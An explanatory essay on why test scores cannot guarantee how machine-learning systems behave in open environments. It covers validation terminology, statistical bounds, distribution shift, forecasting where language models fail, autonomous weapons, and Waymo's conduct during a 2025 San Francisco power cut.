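# Why the reliability and predictability of machine-learning systems cannot be guaranteed in open environments, and what validation data can show

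## Training, validation and test data, and the argument from them

Machine learning is a way of making computer programs from examples instead of hand-written rules. To make a program that tells cancerous moles from harmless ones, developers collect photographs of moles that doctors have already diagnosed, and run an algorithm that adjusts the program until its answers mostly match the diagnoses. They then test the program on photographs they had set aside, count the mistakes and, if the count is low enough, put the program to use. Image classifiers, clinical prediction tools, the vision software of self-driving cars and large language models are all made using some version of this process.

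The evidence that such a program works is therefore a record of its performance on data from before its release. In *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Grote, Genin and Sullivan observe that models often perform impressively under training conditions and then fail in unexpected ways in real settings. They ask whether anything can guarantee that the accuracy carries over. According to a familiar argument, nothing can, at least in an open environment, meaning one where any list of the possible kinds of input, drawn up in advance, would be incomplete. A public road is an open environment, while a conveyor belt that carries one type of bolt under constant light is close to the opposite. The argument starts from a few facts about how people build and test these systems.

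### How developers make a supervised model

In supervised learning, the simplest case, every example comes with its correct answer. Grote and colleagues give the example of email, where the input is a message's text and metadata and the answer is the label "spam" or "not spam". Developers want a function that labels new messages correctly as often as possible. They choose a family of functions, now usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm changes the parameters step by step to reduce the errors on the examples.

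Few errors on the training examples prove very little. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, points out that a program can reach perfect accuracy by memorising every training example and looking up the answer. Given a new message, it would have to guess. Developers therefore divide their data. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this division the "one simple trick" on which the field depends.

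Suppose a company has 60,000 emails that its staff have labelled. *Dataset splitting*, from a University of Cambridge course handbook, lists four phases in the life of a model (training, development, testing and use), and the first three have to share these emails. The company might put 40,000 in a training set, which is used to fit the model's parameters. Another 10,000 form a tuning set, which the developers use to compare trained candidates and choose hyperparameters. These are the settings that training leaves open, such as the number of layers in the network or the size of the steps by which the algorithm changes the parameters. The last 10,000 are the final test set, which nobody should use until these choices have been made. The company then reports the model's performance on that set.

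Developers usually split the data at random, as StatLect's *training validation and test samples* describes. The parts then differ only by chance, which keeps the test fair but also means the test cannot reveal what the whole collection lacks.

### The meanings of "validation"

The word "validation" is confusing here because three professions use it for different activities. In machine learning it traditionally means tuning. Machine Learning Mastery's *What is the Difference Between Test and Validation Datasets?* quotes Brian Ripley's 1996 textbook on pattern recognition, which defines a validation set as data used to tune a classifier and a test set as data used only to assess a finished one. The article also warns that writers in the field often swap the two terms.

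Engineers use "validation" in a broader sense. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) follows the usual engineering distinction, in which verification means checking whether a system meets its specification and validation means checking whether it is fit for its intended safety purpose.

In medicine, validation means testing a tool on patients, and the choice of patients matters. Internal validation uses people from the population that supplied the training data. *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences* (2025) recommends the term "external validation" for a test on an independent dataset, usually from a separate cohort, region or facility. *From bedside to bench* (2026) holds that no tool can count as "fully validated", even after external validation, because populations and care practices keep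 changing.

The sentence "we validated the model on 5,000 patients" may describe a trial at another hospital or the tuning step, in which the developers chose which model to use. *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020), a review of papers on deep learning for medical images, found that 58.7 percent of them used the word for the tuning step alone.

Here, development data means everything developers gather before deployment, whether they use it for training, tuning or testing. Validation data means the part they hold back from training to judge the model. Where the difference matters, its two portions are called the "tuning set" and the "final test set". External validation, as in medicine, means testing any finished model on data from another place or time, or on data that other people collected.

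### What a test score warrants

Say the company's spam filter mislabels 300 of the 10,000 emails in the final test set, a measured error of 3 percent. The company wants to know the true error, which is the probability that the filter mislabels the next email. That probability is defined only relative to a distribution, meaning the probabilities with which inputs and their correct answers occur in a given setting. The true error is the average rate of mistakes over the whole distribution, and the test set is a sample from that distribution, much as an opinion poll samples voters.

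An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 says how far the sample can mislead. For a test set of n examples and any margin e,

P(|measured error − true error| > e) ≤ 2 exp(−2ne²).

The left side is the probability that the measured figure misses the true one by more than e. The right side shrinks quickly as n grows. Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for e gives e = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is about 0.0136 when n = 10,000. The company can therefore be 95 percent confident that the true error is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured 3 percent.

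The margin is inversely proportional to the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many emails. The bound is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible error rate, including 50 percent, where chance fluctuations are largest. For a filter that errs about 3 percent of the time, the normal approximation gives a margin closer to 0.3 percentage points. Dive into Deep Learning uses a one-sided version of the inequality to calculate that a margin of one point takes roughly 15,000 examples, compared with the 10,000 that the normal approximation suggests in the worst case.

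This is a strong result because it holds for any model, however large or opaque, and for any distribution, and nobody needs to understand why the filter works. Grote and colleagues caution that the 95 percent describes the procedure before anyone draws the sample. Afterwards, the company may have an unlucky test set and no way of telling. The filter's measured accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which emails the filter gets wrong.

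The result depends on two conditions. The first is the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that all examples, past and future, come independently from the same distribution. For the score to be useful, this must be the distribution of emails that the company's filter will process in use. Independence can fail without anyone noticing. If the 10,000 test emails consist of 200 near-copies of each of 50 advertising campaigns, they carry far less information than 10,000 independent emails would. The second condition is that the model was fixed before it was tested, so that nothing about the test set influenced the choice of model.

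### Using one test set many times

Testing several models on the same examples already weakens the result a little. Each model carries its own 5 percent risk of a misleading score, and for twenty models those risks can add up to 100 percent. Multiplying the right side of Hoeffding's inequality by the number of models corrects for this. If the developers fixed the list of models in advance, the margin grows only modestly. With 10,000 test examples, it rises from 1.4 percentage points for one model to about 1.8 for twenty and about 2.3 for a thousand.

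Test scores mislead most when developers use them to build the next model. As an extreme example, suppose developers take a thousand "classifiers" that label emails by flipping a coin, and score each of them on the test set. By luck, about half will score slightly above 50 percent and half slightly below. If the developers reverse every answer of the ones below, all thousand will score slightly above 50 percent. A vote of all thousand on each email will then score about 60 percent on that test set, but 50 percent on any other emails. This ten-point inflation is far outside the 2.3-point margin because the final model is built from the test scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) credits Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt with an attack on two-answer tasks in which the inflation grows like √(k/n), for k rounds of testing on n examples.

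Ordinary researchers, who are not trying to cheat on the test set, seem to do much less harm. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly check their progress against the same held-out data, and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert ran a more controlled experiment in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), training 36,000 models on five image and language tasks. In each run they trained 30 candidates with randomly drawn hyperparameters, then compared the candidate that a proper tuning set would select with the one that scored best on the test set.

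Choosing on the test set inflated the score by a statistically significant amount on every task. But it gained nothing in 48 percent of runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 13 percent on a paraphrase-detection task. When there was no gain on CIFAR-10, it was nearly always because both methods picked the same candidate. For 20 of the 24 combinations of model and task in the main comparison, the average inflation was smaller than the variation from repeating the whole procedure with new random splits and starting values. Choosing on the test set also barely changed the rankings of the models.

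That is reassuring about thirty random tries, but they are a much milder form of reuse than years of public competition or a search that reacts to every score. Theory gives some reason for caution. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) proves that when a leaderboard tracks the best result so far on a small, fixed number of criteria, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. If the number of criteria also grows, even just logarithmically, the required size rises to the order of the square root of the number of submissions.

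Still, a developer who has reused a test set too often can fix the problem by collecting a fresh one and using it only once, which takes discipline and money. But whether the examples come from the distribution that the system will meet in use depends on the world outside the laboratory, however carefully the developer handles the test set.

### The argument in five premises

With these pieces in place, the argument against guarantees runs as follows.

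1. Finite data, and not a written specification, fix what a learned system does.
2. A test score is evidence only about the distribution from which the test examples came.
3. An open environment produces inputs from outside that distribution.
4. Validation data have the same gaps as training data.
5. Nothing that anyone can compute from development data alone settles how the system will behave on the missing inputs.

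Therefore, no unconditional guarantee of the system's behaviour in an open environment is available before deployment.

This conclusion is compatible with conditional guarantees, which are proven statements that a given performance follows if certain assumptions hold in deployment. Hoeffding's inequality is one example. The conclusion is also compatible with learning about a system by monitoring it after release. It does not imply that learned systems will fail or that a good test score is worthless.

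An engineer who wants a guarantee can try to prove that the system meets its specification, or can measure how well it performs. Premise 1 is meant to rule out the proof, premises 2 to 4 the measurement, and premise 5 any cleverer calculation on the same data. The case for premises 1 and 2 is already fairly complete, but nothing said so far establishes premises 3 to 5, which make substantive claims about environments, datasets and learning algorithms.

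Premise 1 concerns specifications. In conventional engineering, an inspector can check each component against a written functional specification. For a learned component, according to the National Academies report, a set of training examples replaces that document. The report adds that this specification will always be incomplete, since nobody can collect every possible input, such as every camera image combined with every set of readings from a car's laser scanner. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption of smoothness, which is that an input between two training examples should get a response between their answers. Some learning algorithms have difficulty producing such responses.

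Writing the missing document afterwards is hard. A vision system has to recognise cars, for example, but no one knows how to state in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a car. Some narrow properties can be formally proved, such as that very small changes to an image do not change the answer, but the report finds that the methods do not scale to large networks and that verification has to rely on testing instead. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019), from the car-parts maker DENSO, describes the same difficulty with automatic emergency braking. Pedestrians are young or old and carry bags or umbrellas, and the engineers could not define unambiguously which pedestrians the function covers.

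The structure of the network, the training algorithm and the random starting values also affect a system's behaviour, so the data do not fix it alone. But none of these determines the right answer for an input that the examples leave out, so they don't help someone who wants a guarantee. A better objection is that ordinary specifications are incomplete too, since the people who write them often forget cases. Still, people can read a written specification, see which cases it covers, and sometimes prove that a program handles every one of them, whereas a set of labelled photographs doesn't include a list of the cases it covers.

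The premise also applies only to the learned component. Kuwajima and colleagues suggest enclosing learned models in rule-based safeguards, and engineers can specify a rule such as a maximum speed in the traditional way. This helps less when a rule depends on information that only a learned component can supply. The National Academies give the example of a driver-assistance system that should switch itself off in fog. If it detects fog with machine learning, its safeguard will make mistakes as well.

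Premise 2 follows almost directly from what a test score is. Grote and colleagues state that the theory gives no guarantee once the deployment distribution, which the system meets in use, differs from the training distribution. Kuwajima and colleagues describe how developers routinely overlook this. Training and test data come from the same source, so they resemble each other, but their relation to the data met in actual operation is unknown or assumed without being stated.

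As a partial remedy for the missing specification, Kuwajima and colleagues propose stating in advance what mix of conditions the test data should have, for example 40 percent fine days, 30 percent fine nights, 20 percent rainy days and 10 percent rainy nights. Suppose a pedestrian detector errs on 2 percent of images in the first three conditions and on 20 percent of images from rainy nights. Its error on the test set will be about 3.8 percent. If the same detector is used in a town where rainy nights make up 40 percent of the driving, its error will be 9.2 percent, even though the original measurement was sound. The developers can correct for this change by reweighting the results, because they have measured every condition involved. They cannot do the same for snow, because the test set contains no snowy images, and the detector could fail on every such image without changing the 3.8 percent.

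## Reliability, predictability and guarantees

An engineer who refuses to vouch for that pedestrian detector in snow might mean that it fails too often there (reliability), that nobody can tell which pedestrians it will miss (predictability), or just that nobody can prove it will work (guarantees). One of these complaints can apply to a system without the others, and evidence that addresses one may not address the others.

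### What a reliability figure leaves open

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines reliability, roughly, as the ability of a thing to "perform as required" without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, quotes this definition and objects that it leaves many questions open, starting with what "perform as required" means.

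Engineers quantify reliability as the probability that a system performs as required, under given conditions, for a given time or number of uses. The figure depends on each of these terms. For example, if a classifier labels 99 percent of images correctly and its errors are independent, its reliability is 99 percent for a single image but about 37 percent (0.99 to the power of 100) for labeling a hundred images in a row without a mistake.

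The conditions matter as much. The pedestrian detector's error rate was 3.8 percent in one mix of weather and 9.2 percent in another. Developers often respond by stating an operational domain, the conditions (place, weather, users, tasks) in which people are meant to use the system. That helps, but a domain such as "city streets, day and night, rain or shine" still allows many mixes of conditions, each with its own failure rate.

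The spam filter's 3 percent error rate gives a lost job offer the same weight as an advertisement that slips through. A company whose only requirement is to avoid losing legitimate messages would count far fewer failures in the same 10,000 emails.

It would be convenient if the choice of measure made little difference, because a good system was good by all of them. A Stanford team whose work CSET funded and summarised checked this on more than 500 image models that recognised animals, cancers or types of land use. The team used five measures:

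- accuracy on images like the training images
- accuracy on slightly different images, such as scans from another manufacturer's machine
- the ability to notice that an image is of an unfamiliar kind
- how well the model's stated confidence matched its actual success
- resistance to images that someone had altered to fool it

Almost every change the team made to the training improved only one of the five measures, which had little correlation with one another. The main exception was pre-training, in which a model first learns a loosely related task from other data. It improved the team's combined score by more than 10 percent but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar images. CSET notes that if the measures are this independent, improving the laboratory scores might not improve performance in the real world, which nobody measured.

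### Predicting how often and predicting which

Someone can know a system's failure rate without knowing which inputs it will fail on. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes research on forecasting the successes and failures of AI systems, illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars. All six have the same average performance, 62.5 percent, but they differ in how easily a passenger can predict their failures. Car A does badly on winding roads and car B in fog, so a passenger can decide whether to get in by checking the map for A or the weather for B. For cars C and D, the passenger has to check both. The results of cars E and F follow no simple rule based on winding roads and fog.

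The paper also offers a definition. In its simplest version, let V be 1 if the system succeeds on an input i and 0 if it fails. A forecaster looks at i before the system runs and states a probability of success, p(i). Unpredictability is the smallest average penalty that any forecaster in a chosen family F can achieve:

Q = min over p in F of E[(p(i) − V)²].

The squared penalty is the Brier score, one of several suitable choices. The family F represents the forecaster's resources, such as data, computing power and the features it can observe. Car A is predictable for a forecaster who knows how winding the road is and much less so for one who doesn't, so predictability depends on the forecaster as well as the system. Some of the penalty may be unavoidable. If success on an input is random with probability 0.7, the best possible forecast is 0.7, and its average penalty is still 0.7 × 0.3²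 + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

### Three awkward cases

A clock that is always ten minutes slow has zero reliability if it is required to show the right time. It is still perfectly predictable, because a forecaster who says "wrong" every time never incurs a penalty. In the paper, any system that always fails counts as perfectly predictable in this way, which is why the paper aims for a balance between predictability and success.

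The clock is still useful because its owner knows the error and can add ten minutes. A translation program that turned every sentence into different nonsense would also have Q = 0, but nobody could correct its output. The definition covers predicting whether an output will be right, but not predicting the output itself.

A second system is a classifier that gets 1 percent of images wrong, with errors on images where no user would expect them. The best available forecast gives every image a 0.99 probability of being classified correctly, for an average penalty of 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99² = 0.0099. When failures are rare, a forecaster who knows only the overall error rate can therefore get a good Brier score without being able to predict any individual error.

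Two other measures, calibration and discrimination, distinguish the kinds of knowledge. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the inputs it gives an 80 percent chance of success do succeed. Discrimination is how well it gives higher chances to successes than to failures. This is usually measured by the AUROC ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

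The scattered classifier is perfectly calibrated and has an AUROC of 0.5. Its users have to check all hundred answers to find the one error they probably contain. If the same errors all fell among blurred photographs, and these made up 2 percent of the total, users would need to check only two answers in every hundred.

The last case is a system that is right 99.9 percent of the time but fails for all its users at once. Suppose a million people each send it one request a day. If errors are independent, about a thousand people get a wrong answer each day, and a help desk can plan for that. If errors come from a common fault, everyone gets a correct answer on 999 days out of a thousand, and on the other day all million get a wrong one. The reliability per request is the same in both cases. Learned systems are prone to common faults because every copy of a model has the same parameters and so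 the same weaknesses.

Such faults are also hard to find by testing. A million test requests on an ordinary day would turn up no errors, because for this purpose they amount to a single observation of one day. This is the same problem as with the near-identical advertising emails, on a larger scale.

### Kinds of guarantee

A statistical guarantee, such as the one given by Hoeffding's inequality, holds with probability 1 − d, where d is a small allowance for drawing an unlucky sample. The spam filter's margin of 1.4 percentage points was for d = 0.05, and reducing d to one in a million raises it to only about 2.7 points, so an unlucky sample is fairly easy to guard against. However, d does not account for a change in the distribution.

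A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a set S and needs no probabilities. One example is a proof that very small changes to an image do not change a classifier's answer. Such a guarantee requires a definition of S, which is easy to give for images that differ from a given photograph by at most one shade of grey per pixel, but not for images that contain a pedestrian.

Statistical and worst-case guarantees about a system in use are both conditional, meaning they hold only if certain assumptions do. The spam filter's margin applies to future emails if they come from the tested distribution, and the proof about altered images applies to the next image if it lies in S.

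None of these guarantees necessarily makes failures predictable. Even with a proof that the classifier with scattered errors is wrong on at most 1 percent of images, its users still couldn't predict which images it would get wrong.

### "Known unknowns" in war

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), a report on military autonomous systems for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), claims that these systems will suffer failures that are "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate". This influential claim goes further than saying that their reliability and predictability cannot be guaranteed.

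To perform as intended, an autonomous system has to collect data that are complete, relevant and accurate, and that match the data used to develop and test it. This is difficult in war, where conditions are harsh and changeable and an enemy is trying to interfere. According to the report, real battlefields will always vary more than the limited sample of data on which developers build and check a system. Its performance in tests therefore may not carry over to the battlefield.

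Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes how a camera trained in the glare of a desert test range might misread the reflection of a headlight on a foggy morning, and how an enemy might feed a scouting robot false location data so that it marks the wrong street as safe. It also describes a demonstration in October 2020 in which a company's targeting software marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets.

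Whether testing has revealed a failure matters legally because some rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, depend on what an attacker can expect. One such rule forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive. If tests show that a camera mistakes trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error. But if an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of radiators for people and no test included radiators, soldiers have no reason to doubt the sensor until after the attack, though they are still bound by humanitarian law.

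Holland Michel concludes that data problems have significant implications for how this law applies to autonomous systems. In comments to Popular Science, he asked how anyone could enshrine accountability for a weapon that could fail in ways nobody could have anticipated with existing testing techniques.

The claim that failures are "inevitable" is the easier part to defend. If a system fails with probability 0.001 on each independent use, the probability of at least one failure in 5,000 uses is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99 percent. The same reasoning applies to a rifle. In a statement that UNIDIR (2021) released with the report, Holland Michel grants that all complex weapon systems fail, but he thinks autonomous ones differ because their failures are so varied and hard to foresee.

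"Impossible to anticipate" seems too strong if it means that nobody can think of the failures beforehand, since someone did think of the radiators. But people can't list every possible failure or say how often each will occur in the next war. The military planner is therefore worse off than the user of the scattered classifier, who at least knows the overall rate. Holland Michel's remark is also narrower than the report's claim, because it covers only existing testing techniques, and people might anticipate more failures with better ones.

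### Do language models fail where people expect?

The predictable-AI programme aims to develop such techniques. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that it is no longer feasible to prove that a general-purpose system will succeed on every input, and that knowing its average performance is no longer enough. The practical aim is to predict where a system will succeed and use it there. These predictions can come from a person, the system's own stated confidence, or a second model trained on records of the first one's successes and failures. The paper defines the "validity envelope" as the largest set of situations in which the predicted success rate stays above a chosen level and the predictions are accurate enough.

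The simplest operating envelope for a language model would be the questions that people find easy. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, using 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. They asked each model questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information, in 15 natural phrasings. They also used a survey of what people found hard to score each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, where the score was the percentage of people expected to fail.

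The models got more questions wrong as the questions became harder for people, so people's expectations helped predict errors. But the models made errors at almost every level of difficulty. The one exception was GPT-4, which was nearly perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model got even 60 percent of the easiest questions right, after allowing for lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard questions. Newer models also left fewer questions unanswered and gave plausible wrong answers instead.

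In a second survey, people judged whether the models' answers were correct. They rarely accepted wrong answers as right for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where answers are simple to check, but such mistakes were not rare for other questions.

These results are now dated. The participants were mostly not experts, and the study left out models that use external tools or sophisticated reasoning techniques. In a follow-up document, Zhou and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures from 2024 models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they describe these as anecdotal. The study is still a clear example of a feature that predicts failure quite well overall but does not identify any region free of failure.

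### Forecasts from the demands of a task

Human difficulty is a single number, but a question can be hard in many ways, so several of the same researchers broke difficulty into parts. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, define 18 scales for the demands of a question, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences or length. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 and above, with a written description of every level. GPT-4o, another language model, used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks (standard test collections), and its ratings agreed closely with those of a five-person panel.

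The team then ran 15 language models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. One small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. This is consistent with its scores of 90.5 percent on a set of school mathematics problems, where the demand is typically level 2, and 13.3 percent on a set of olympiad problems, where it is about 4 and sometimes 5. Both sets are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, so a single average over the two would have hidden the difference.

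For the actual forecasts, the researchers trained a separate forecaster for each language model. It received the 18 demand levels, plus a measure of how hard the answer is to guess, and returned a probability of success. They tested it on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks they had held out entirely, and on whole benchmarks they had held out:

| Questions being forecast | AUROC | Average calibration error |
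|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.04 |

A language model fine-tuned to forecast success from the text of each question matched the 0.84 on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on unfamiliar tasks, and much further on unfamiliar benchmarks. Using a model's average accuracy as the forecast for every question gives 0.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that forecasts based on demand levels worsen less on unfamiliar questions because they rely less on accidental features of the questions. A chemistry question and a legal puzzle may require the same level of reasoning, so a question on an unfamiliar topic can still have familiar demand levels.

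An AUROC of 0.75 is well above chance, but its practical value depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. Suppose the forecasts for successes and for failures follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 90 percent of the failures in advance, a user would have to set aside about 63 percent of the questions that the system would have answered correctly, or about 45 percent at an AUROC of 0.84. Forecasts this accurate may be good enough for a company choosing which of several models to send a question to. Used as a safety filter, they would block a large share of the questions the system would have answered correctly and still miss one failure in ten.

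The good calibration is perhaps the more useful result, because it lets someone with a thousand unfamiliar questions estimate fairly well how many the system will get right, provided the questions resemble these benchmarks about as much as the benchmarks resemble each other. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same demand levels to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model answers.

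These results contradict part of Holland Michel's claim, if it was meant to cover learned systems in general. Researchers can anticipate many failures on tasks that the forecaster never saw in training. However, all 15 models predate spring 2025, and the scales leave out navigation, robotics and systems that process images or sound, which account for much of UNIDIR's concern. The questions also came from people who wanted to measure the models, whereas an enemy would look for inputs that the forecaster wrongly marks as safe.

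The forecaster is also a learned model with its own development data. In a preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) reported that forecasts on unfamiliar benchmarks worsened mainly for the reasoning models, whose AUROC dropped by between 0.05 and 0.11. They attributed the losses mostly to gaps in the data, since 63 tasks don't cover all combinations of demands and very hard questions were scarce. They expect better coverage to make the forecasts as good as they were on familiar tasks. This hypothesis concerns combinations of the 18 demands they chose to measure. If a new kind of input is hard for some other reason, its demand levels may look ordinary and the forecast will be too optimistic. Similarly, a fog detector developed without data on a certain kind of fog may leave the driver-assistance system switched on.

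## What makes an environment open

How often a system meets a kind of input that its developers never considered depends on where people use it. The opposite of an open environment is a closed one, where somebody could write a full list of the possible kinds of input, or a rule that generates it. Most settings fall somewhere in between:

| Setting | What people can list beforehand | Where surprises come from |
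|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | Every legal position, by way of the rules | Nowhere, as far as the game goes |
| Fenced factory cell | The parts, the lighting, the robot's movements | Damaged parts, worn grippers, a person who gets past the fence |
| Hospital | Wards, scanners, known diagnoses | New diseases and treatments, new habits of record-keeping |
| Public road | Traffic laws, signs, common vehicles | New vehicles, improvised roadworks, odd combinations of events |
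| Battlefield | One's own equipment, the mapped terrain | Whatever the enemy devises |
| Live internet | Protocols and file formats | Anything that anyone publishes |

The last column can only give examples, because anything it names is on a list from then on.

An environment is open if it can produce kinds of input that the developers did not anticipate, and this has little to do with its size. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ legal positions, and good players often reach one that nobody has seen before, but every new position is of a familiar kind and follows the same rules. A small clinic with thirty patients a day is more open than chess. A factory cell is closed only as long as people keep its conditions the same. The National Academies report describes a robot whose success at grasping objects dropped drastically when the scene or the shape of its gripper changed. UNIDIR's report stressed that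 some people on the battlefield actively try to produce inputs that the developers did not anticipate, and some people do the same on the internet.

Whether an input counts as a new kind depends on how finely inputs are sorted. A single kind called "objects on the road" would cover everything a car meets there, while treating each arrangement of pixels as its own kind would make every different photograph new. It is more useful to group inputs by how the system should respond to them. A self-driving car can treat red and blue vans alike, but it has to give way to a fire engine, so fire engines belong to a separate kind. Openness therefore depends on the task. The same road is a very open environment for a self-driving car but a nearly closed one for a radar that only measures speed.

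### How the deployment distribution can change

Novel inputs are only one way in which use can differ from development. Write x for an input and y for its correct answer. The probability of meeting the two together can be split up in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

Here P(y|x) is the probability of the answer given the input, and P(x|y) is the probability of the input given the answer. The subscripts "dev" and "use" mark the development data and the deployment distribution.

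The mildest change is a new mix of familiar inputs. In covariate shift, P_use(x) ≠ P_dev(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. The town with more rainy nights is an example, since a pedestrian in the rain is still a pedestrian. Developers can estimate the new error rate by giving each test example the weight

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_dev(x).

According to a National Academies report, learning algorithms tend to accept more errors on rare cases in return for fewer on common ones, so errors increase when the rare cases become common. The report mentions medical imaging systems that developers train at a university hospital and then install where many patients are military veterans or live in rural areas.

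The mix of labels can change too. In label shift, P_use(y) ≠ P_dev(y) while P(x|y) stays the same. Suppose a model flags 90 percent of X-rays that show pneumonia and 10 percent of those that don't. At a hospital where 30 percent of the patients have pneumonia, about 79 percent of its flags are correct. At a clinic where 3 percent have it, only about 22 percent are. A flag is much weaker evidence of disease at the clinic, even though pneumonia looks the same on the images and the model flags it at the same rate. Anyone who knows what share of the clinic's patients have pneumonia can correct for this with Bayes' rule.

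Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer, so that P_use(y|x) ≠ P_dev(y|x) for reasons other than a new mix of answers. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many of the early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated, so the same description of a patient called for a different estimate. Concept shift can be hard to notice because the inputs may look the same as before, and only new diagnoses reveal it.

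The correction by weights fails for novel inputs. These form a set A with P_dev(A) = 0 and P_use(A) > 0, so calculating w would mean dividing by zero. Snow was such a set for the pedestrian detector. A new disease is also a novel answer, with P_dev(y) = 0. In practice, the correction also fails if inputs in A were possible during development but so rare that nobody collected an example, because the developers then have no measured errors on A to reweight.

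The system can also change its own environment. The deployment distribution then depends on the model f that people install, which can be written

P_use(x, y) = D_f(x, y),

where a different model would produce a different D. Researchers call this performativity. Epidemiological models, for instance, inform decisions about lockdowns, which change the number of infections that the models were meant to predict. Saria and Subbaswamy (2019), in *Tutorial*, point to predictive policing. If a program sends officers to districts with many recorded crimes, they will record more crimes there, and the new records will seem to confirm the program's forecasts. Data from before the release come from a world without the program in it.

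An adversary makes the distribution depend on f deliberately. From a set S(x) of alterations that would leave the correct answer unchanged, the attacker picks

x′ = the member of S(x) on which f is most likely to be wrong.

Researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. The National Academies report that accuracy under attack has not risen much above 70 percent on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to small malicious changes in images. A low average error rate offers little protection against an attacker. If an attacker can find the scattered 1 percent of images that a classifier gets wrong and submits only those, the classifier's error rate is 100 percent.

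In real settings, several things usually change at once. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a pneumonia model that performed well at the hospital where researchers had trained it and significantly worse at two other hospital networks. Patients, equipment and working habits can all differ between hospitals. Saria and Subbaswamy add that developers generally can't collect data in advance from every place where a model might be used, because some places may be unspecified or may not exist yet.

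### Novelty inside the operational domain

The National Academies report holds that many applications operate in "open worlds", where any system will encounter novel objects, vehicles or diseases even within a carefully stated operational domain. This is plausible because a domain describes the conditions in which a system operates but little of what it may encounter there. For example, the domain "city streets in dry weather" would include a new type of delivery robot that goes on sale next year.

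The report concludes that systems in an open world must be able to detect novelty and respond to it safely, and that their makers need a process for continuing development after release. This process involves collecting data on what is new, retraining the system and adjusting its behaviour.

Even slight novelty can matter. The National Academies describe racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second, using a controller that had learned by trial and error. Once the track "was changed a bit", human champions easily outperformed the drones, because what the drones had learned did not carry over. Their report cites a paper for the victory but none for the reversal, though it mentions similar results in car-racing games.

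The drone-racing example is better evidence of brittleness than of openness. A racetrack is almost a closed environment, and the drones failed only after someone changed it. But a human pilot would have considered racing on the changed track the same task, and a domain description such as "indoor drone racing" would have covered both tracks.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights across the affected area went dark. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, had hundreds of driverless taxis there.

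Waymo's engineers had prepared for dark traffic signals. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. In some cases a car also sends a request to a remote human agent and waits for confirmation that it is safe to proceed. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo's statement from just after the power cut, describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment that had been effective during smaller outages.

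Some signals had failed by noon, and for several hours the cars handled them without notable trouble. By about 5 p.m. the cars were sending agents far more requests than usual. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars waited at dark junctions while traffic built up around them. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its ride service and began parking the cars or calling them back to their depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still off.

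That day the cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. Between noon and 11 p.m., Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the count includes stops with other causes, such as congestion and other drivers' erratic behaviour.

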